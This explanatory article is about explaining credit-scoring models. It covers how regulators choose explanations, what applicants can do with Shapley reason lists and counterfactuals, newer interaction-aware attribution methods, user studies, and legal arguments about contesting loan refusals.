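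| Policy | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 2.8 points |
| Simple model that uses only card use | 5.1 points |
| Any model, with a check on the effect of late payments | 2.0 points |
| Any model, with a check on the effect of card use | 0 points |

The simple model leaves the regulator worse off than no regulation would, because it ignores late payments. A check on late payments lets the regulator correct the average level of risk but not the treatment of card users. A check on card use removes the disagreement completely and keeps the rest of the lender's model, including the interaction.

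Blattner and colleagues conclude that regulators should choose an explanation that fits their disagreement with the lender, but many explanation tools are designed to summarise as much of a model's behaviour as possible. In this example, such a tool would miss the problem by picking late payments, which account for more of the variation in the lender's predictions. If the regulator is concerned about racial gaps, the best features to examine are those that predict an applicant's racial group, even if other features predict default better.

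The same rule shows when a regulator should insist on an additive model. Suppose the regulator can now examine both features together and agrees with the lender about their average effects, but believes the interaction reflects a few unusual years and will not last. The best linear summary of the lender's model is the additive imitation described earlier, which is exactly the model the regulator wants. The check finds nothing wrong because a list of separate effects cannot reveal a disagreement about how they combine, yet each of the lender's four predictions differs by 2.75 points from the one the regulator wants. Requiring an additive model would remove this gap. The regulator could also ask for a summary that includes the interaction, which would reveal the disagreement.

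If the lender and the regulator agree on the right prediction for every applicant and differ only over which applicants matter most, there is no reason to restrict the model, because a sufficiently flexible one can give everyone the right prediction. Requiring a simple model forces a compromise between groups, which creates a conflict between the lender and the regulator. This assumes there is enough data to learn the right predictions, which is a strong assumption for groups with few past borrowers.

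Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They predicted default with boosted trees and 518 variables, and used names and locations to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. A simple linear model reduced this gap only to about 3.5 points and predicted default considerably less well. With a complex model and a general-purpose explanation, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and with an explanation aimed at group differences it was close to zero. Predictions remained good in both cases. In a separate test, where the regulator was concerned about a recession, complex models could also outperform the simple one in both good and bad economic conditions.

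The simple model in these tests was a linear regression on a few variables, much cruder than a modern GAM. Since GAMs come close to boosted trees on public credit data, requiring one might reduce accuracy much less than these results suggest. In the theory, the regulator can also order the lender to change the effects that the explanation reveals. An applicant who receives four reasons for a refusal can use them to correct an error or apply again, but cannot make the lender change the model.

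## What can a person do with an additive explanation?

Refused applicants can use a lender's list of reasons to find a mistake in their file, improve their next application or contest the decision. The lender's staff can use similar lists to check the model. These purposes need different information, so a list that is good enough for finding a mistake can mislead an applicant planning the next application.

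### Finding a mistake

Short additive lists are most useful for finding wrong data. An applicant who reads "late payments" on a notice and has never paid late knows something is wrong, regardless of how the model combined late payments with other factors. Such mistakes are common. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that about one in four of the 1,001 consumers in its study had found errors in their credit reports that might affect their scores. About 5 percent had errors that could make their loans more expensive.

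A person can spot errors in their file mostly from the names of the features, along with the recorded values if the lender gives them. Somebody who uses half their credit limit has no reason to question "credit utilization" unless they see that the file lists it as 101 percent. The shares suggest what to check first, but the lender has to rerun the model on the corrected file to find out whether a correction would reverse the decision. In the earlier example with two duplicate late payments, deleting one that the lender recorded by mistake lowers the risk by only 1 point.

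Short lists are also easy to compare and check. A debt adviser can count how often each reason appears in 200 clients' notices, and an auditor can confirm that the shares add up to the gap from the reference group.

Experiments support using short lists to describe additive models. In a study of 3,800 people published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants models of apartment prices that made the same predictions but used either two features or eight, with the formula either displayed or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. However, people who saw a formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Because these models were additive, the experiments do not show that a short list describes an interacting model well.

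### How readers interpret the shares

Experts misread these explanations too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model using either SHAP or a GAM's own curves, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Hidden interactions cannot fully account for these mistakes, because a GAM's curves are the model itself.

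Mistakes also appear in published research. Sarpong and Commey found papers stating that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. That is wrong even for a linear model, where the prediction would change by the feature's coefficient.

*EUCA* (2021) reports a study in which 32 laypeople worked with mock-ups of AI tools. The participants found bar charts of attributions easy to read, but some assumed that the bars showed causes or that the features acted independently. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a health prediction, and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The chart did not support that plan, partly because exercise can affect body weight.

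The way an explanation is displayed can change what people do. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with an interactive diagram of causes and effects. The choice of tool affected how often people changed inputs that made no difference to the outcome, and the diagram improved their understanding of the model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested attributions in a decision task, where they helped people only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions.

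*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) is more favourable to the Shapley rule. It asked 34 people, recruited online without regard to machine learning expertise, to divide a patient's disease risk between fever and cough in a model where the risk arises only if both are present. An equal split was the most common answer, which suggests that equal division seems fair to many people who have to divide a joint effect. But participants had to give one number per symptom, so the study could not show how many would have preferred to attribute the risk to the combination.

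A lender could at least warn readers about the limits of a Shapley list. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that present an explanation in accessible terms and state its limitations. For a Shapley list, the most useful warning would be that a feature's share is not the improvement an applicant can expect from changing that feature.

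### What would have changed the decision

People affected by a decision often prefer to hear how they could get a better result, according to research by the psychologist Ruth Byrne cited in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). A counterfactual explanation can tell them this by describing a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output, ideally the smallest such change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

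A counterfactual can state a joint condition that a ranked list leaves out. Suppose an applicant has heavy card use and a large overdraft, and could pay off either or both. The table shows three models that give this applicant the same risk and the same Shapley values.

| | Debts duplicate each other | Debts add up | Debts reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither debt | 5% | 5% | 5% |
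| Risk with either debt alone | 15% | 10.5% | 6% |
| Risk with both debts | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Shapley value of each debt | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| What gets the applicant under a limit of 11% | Paying off both | Paying off either | Paying off either |
| What gets the applicant under a limit of 8% | Paying off both | Paying off both | Paying off either |

All three lists would read "50 percent card use, 50 percent overdraft". An applicant who can afford to pay off only one debt needs to know whether that would be enough, and only the counterfactual answers this. But the counterfactual does not show how the model works. With a limit of 11 percent, the additive and reinforcing models lead to the same counterfactual statement, although paying off one debt lowers the risk by 5.5 points in the additive model and by 10 in the reinforcing one.

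A decision often has many correct counterfactuals. Under the earlier rule about three of five warning signs, an applicant with all five must remove three, and there are ten ways to choose them. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* separates necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a type of sufficient reason. Someone given one sufficient set of changes does not learn which changes, if any, are necessary.

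### What reason lists and counterfactuals assume

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses counterfactuals together with the reasons given in American credit notices, because both highlight a few features and leave out the rest. A lender that compares an applicant with the average tends to name the applicant's worst deficiencies, while a counterfactual shows the easiest way to reach the approval threshold. A counterfactual may therefore conceal that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

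Both kinds of explanation assume that people can change one feature without changing the others. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has two years in the job has 44 points. The lender can truthfully say that $6,000 more income or three more years would have been enough. But if the applicant takes a new job that pays $8,000 more, the years go back to zero and the total is 48. Staying two more years and getting a $2,000 raise brings it to 50. This scorecard is additive and its points are exact, so a simpler model would not solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the combined effect of a higher income and a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic world.

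The choice of features also depends on how they are put on a common scale. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in the job, while in another's it might take $10,000, so the same applicant could get different advice from each. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for this applicant. Income may be the useful feature to name for someone who can move to a better-paid job immediately, but someone who would have to work hard for six months to get a raise might do better to wait until they have been in the job long enough.

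A lender also knows little about the rest of an applicant's life. An applicant might need a new job for its health insurance, even though staying in the current one would help them get credit. If the notice doesn't mention length of employment, the applicant may change jobs without realizing that this lowers the score.

Finally, such advice assumes that the model is stable, has effects that run in one direction and makes a yes-or-no decision. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a different model a year later. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender has to honour. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could stay too long. Income and debt might interact, so that extra debt counts against an applicant at a low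 income and in their favour at a higher one. Even if the advice works, the applicant may get a loan at a higher interest rate than they wanted.

Barocas and colleagues do not think better software alone can solve these problems. To give useful advice, a lender would have to learn about an applicant's health, family and plans. This would invade the applicant's privacy, which is part of the autonomy that explanations are supposed to protect. Choosing what to disclose also gives the lender power, which it could use to steer people towards the loan that earns it the most. An interactive tool would let applicants try out changes and choose for themselves, but with enough attempts somebody could reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, and call for research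 on what people do after receiving an explanation.

### Lists that show how a feature acts

Some recent methods keep one entry per feature but include information about interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures each feature's effect twice. The standalone effect is the change in the output when a reference case receives the applicant's value for that feature. The effect in context is the change when the applicant's value replaces the reference value and the rest of the applicant's file stays the same. The difference between the two effects is the feature's interaction with the rest of the file. In practice, the method averages these effects over 100 or more reference cases.

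Each feature then gets one of six labels. An inactive feature has no relevant effect, and a standalone feature has about the same effect both ways. The examples below illustrate the other four, using a single reference case. The first three come from the earlier lending models, and the figures for credit history are invented.

| Label | Example | Standalone effect on risk | Effect in context |
|---|---|---|---|
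| Amplified | Late payment in a file with heavy card use | +3 points | +14 points |
| Redundant | One of two late payments that duplicate each other | +10 points | +1 point |
| Gated | Late payment in a file with light card use, where the reference applicant uses cards heavily | +14 points | +3 points |
| Reversed | Long credit history that helps the reference applicant but hurts this one | −2 points | +3 points |

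A redundant feature loses most of its effect because the other late payment already produces that effect, while a gated feature loses most of its effect because the condition that makes late payments so risky is missing. The size of an interaction cannot distinguish them. Oh gives an example with two yes-or-no rules in which the pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases. The method distinguishes them by checking whether the other features alone reproduce at least half of the lost effect.

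Oh tested the labels on models trained on data generated from known formulas. The method correctly identified 74 percent of redundant features and 76 percent of gated ones, while a rule that used only Shapley values and the sign of the pairwise interaction identified none of them. When Oh applied similar labelling rules to Shapley interaction values and the total attribution of the other features, the results were about as good as the new method's. The labels are therefore the main contribution, and lenders could add them to software they already have.

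In four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of entries with nearly identical SHAP values and clear labels, and found that 45 to 57 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset, had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction added about $7,200 on average to the effect of smoking for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for smokers below 30. A reader who saw a label such as "amplified" would know that the effect of smoking on charges varies. But the label does not identify the other feature involved, which takes a further calculation to find, and it depends on how large an effect the user considers relevant.

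*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) starts from a counterfactual and divides the improvement among the features that changed. It cuts each feature's change into small steps, treats every step as a player and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps, whereas the ordinary Shapley value splits each interaction equally. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches what Integrated Gradients would give for the interaction. For x₁x₂², with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, that limit is one third for x₁ and two thirds for x₂.

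Belahcen and Mussard call this split the ground truth and the equal split biased. That goes too far, because the thirds also come from a rule, which moves both inputs together in a straight line. If either input stays at 0, the whole product disappears, which is a reasonable argument for splitting it equally.

They also tested the method on the German loans dataset, where the order of the features changed for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3 percent). One applicant's counterfactual had a checking account and a better credit history, and the interaction between these two features was worth 0.132 on a score from 0 to 1. An equal split gives each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gives 0.114 to the account and 0.018 to the credit history.

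The method is harder to apply in this example because an applicant either has a checking account or doesn't. For categories without intermediate values, the method can use a mixture of the outputs at the two ends. If it does this for both features in a pair, the interaction grows in proportion to the product of their steps, and the split is equal again. An unequal split between two yes-or-no features must therefore rely on outputs for applicants who cannot exist. The method makes more sense for quantities such as income.

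In a test on handwritten digits, Belahcen and Mussard changed a 1 into a 7 one pixel at a time, starting with the pixels each method ranked most important. The model gave the 7 a probability of at least 50 percent after four changes with Aumann-SHAP and after five with the equal split. Over the whole sequence, the two methods were almost tied. In a heart disease model, Aumann-SHAP changed cholesterol's share of a three-way interaction from positive to negative. Belahcen and Mussard warn that a wrong sign could misdirect treatment, but the whole interaction was only 0.01, so the example is weak evidence of a practical danger.

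### Do people understand a model better when they see interactions?

Few studies have directly tested what people can do with an additive explanation. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), participants studied eight bird photographs with explanations of a model's answers. They then saw only the explanations for five more photographs and guessed which of two answers the model had given. They guessed more accurately when the explanations included pairwise terms. Part of this gain could come from seeing more features, since each pair shows two. Recognizing birds is also very different from planning a loan application.

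The lay participants in *EUCA* had more trouble, and few could read a heatmap that showed how two features combined. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) noted that interactions are often hard to visualize and understand, and called for advanced user studies. Five years later, Oh had not tested the six labels on people either, and named such a test as the next step. A fair test would give some people a plain list and others a list with labels or pairs, then ask both groups what the model would do if one feature changed.

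Until somebody runs such a test, the main argument for adding interactions is accuracy. The evidence that readers cope well with short lists is also indirect, but it favours describing a large interaction in one plain sentence over listing every pair.

### Contesting a refusal

An applicant who is refused a loan can contest the decision because they believe the lender got it wrong, or accept it for now and ask how to improve. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on improvement and neglected contesting. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid the loan, or because the model overestimated the risk for people with a file like theirs.

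Explanations rarely prove that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. Most people would rightly suspect an error in the model, but the error could be in its predictions for larger loans, and this refusal might still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals and LIME, even combined with sound intuitions, reveal only that there is an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. This helps staff who are checking the model, because they can investigate all of those cases, but it gives the applicant weak grounds for a reversal.

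Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The applicant could show that the file contains wrong values and that correcting them would change the decision, that the lender overlooked other evidence that should overrule the model, or that equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant. An additive list can help with wrong values, as described above. It can't show whether another model would have approved the loan, because it explains only the model the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence.

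Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations are the wrong kind of answer for a consumer. People expect a judge to justify a ruling with facts, law and argument, not to describe which neurons fired. Górski thinks a bank should similarly explain how the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions support its refusal to lend. On this view, a lender that sends out weights or formulas complies with the rules only formally, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction". Górski's evidence includes earlier studies in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation software.

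The comparison with a judge is a good argument for writing explanations in ordinary language, but a persuasive justification need not describe the reasons the model used. Górski suggests that language models, supported by logical rules, could eventually write these justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software. If that output is a Shapley list, the text could justify two separate penalties convincingly without mentioning the interaction that caused the refusal. A lender would need to test the justification against the model, for example by changing the inputs it cites.

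*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different. The right in the EU's AI Act will also be delayed in practice, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), writing on AI and credit scoring, propose treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary to handle them. One applicant has little to compare a refusal with, but an intermediary that collected thousands of refusals could notice that a lender often cites the same wrong data, or that its reasons change when it retrains its model. Short lists of reasons in a standard format would suit this work well because the intermediary could count them.
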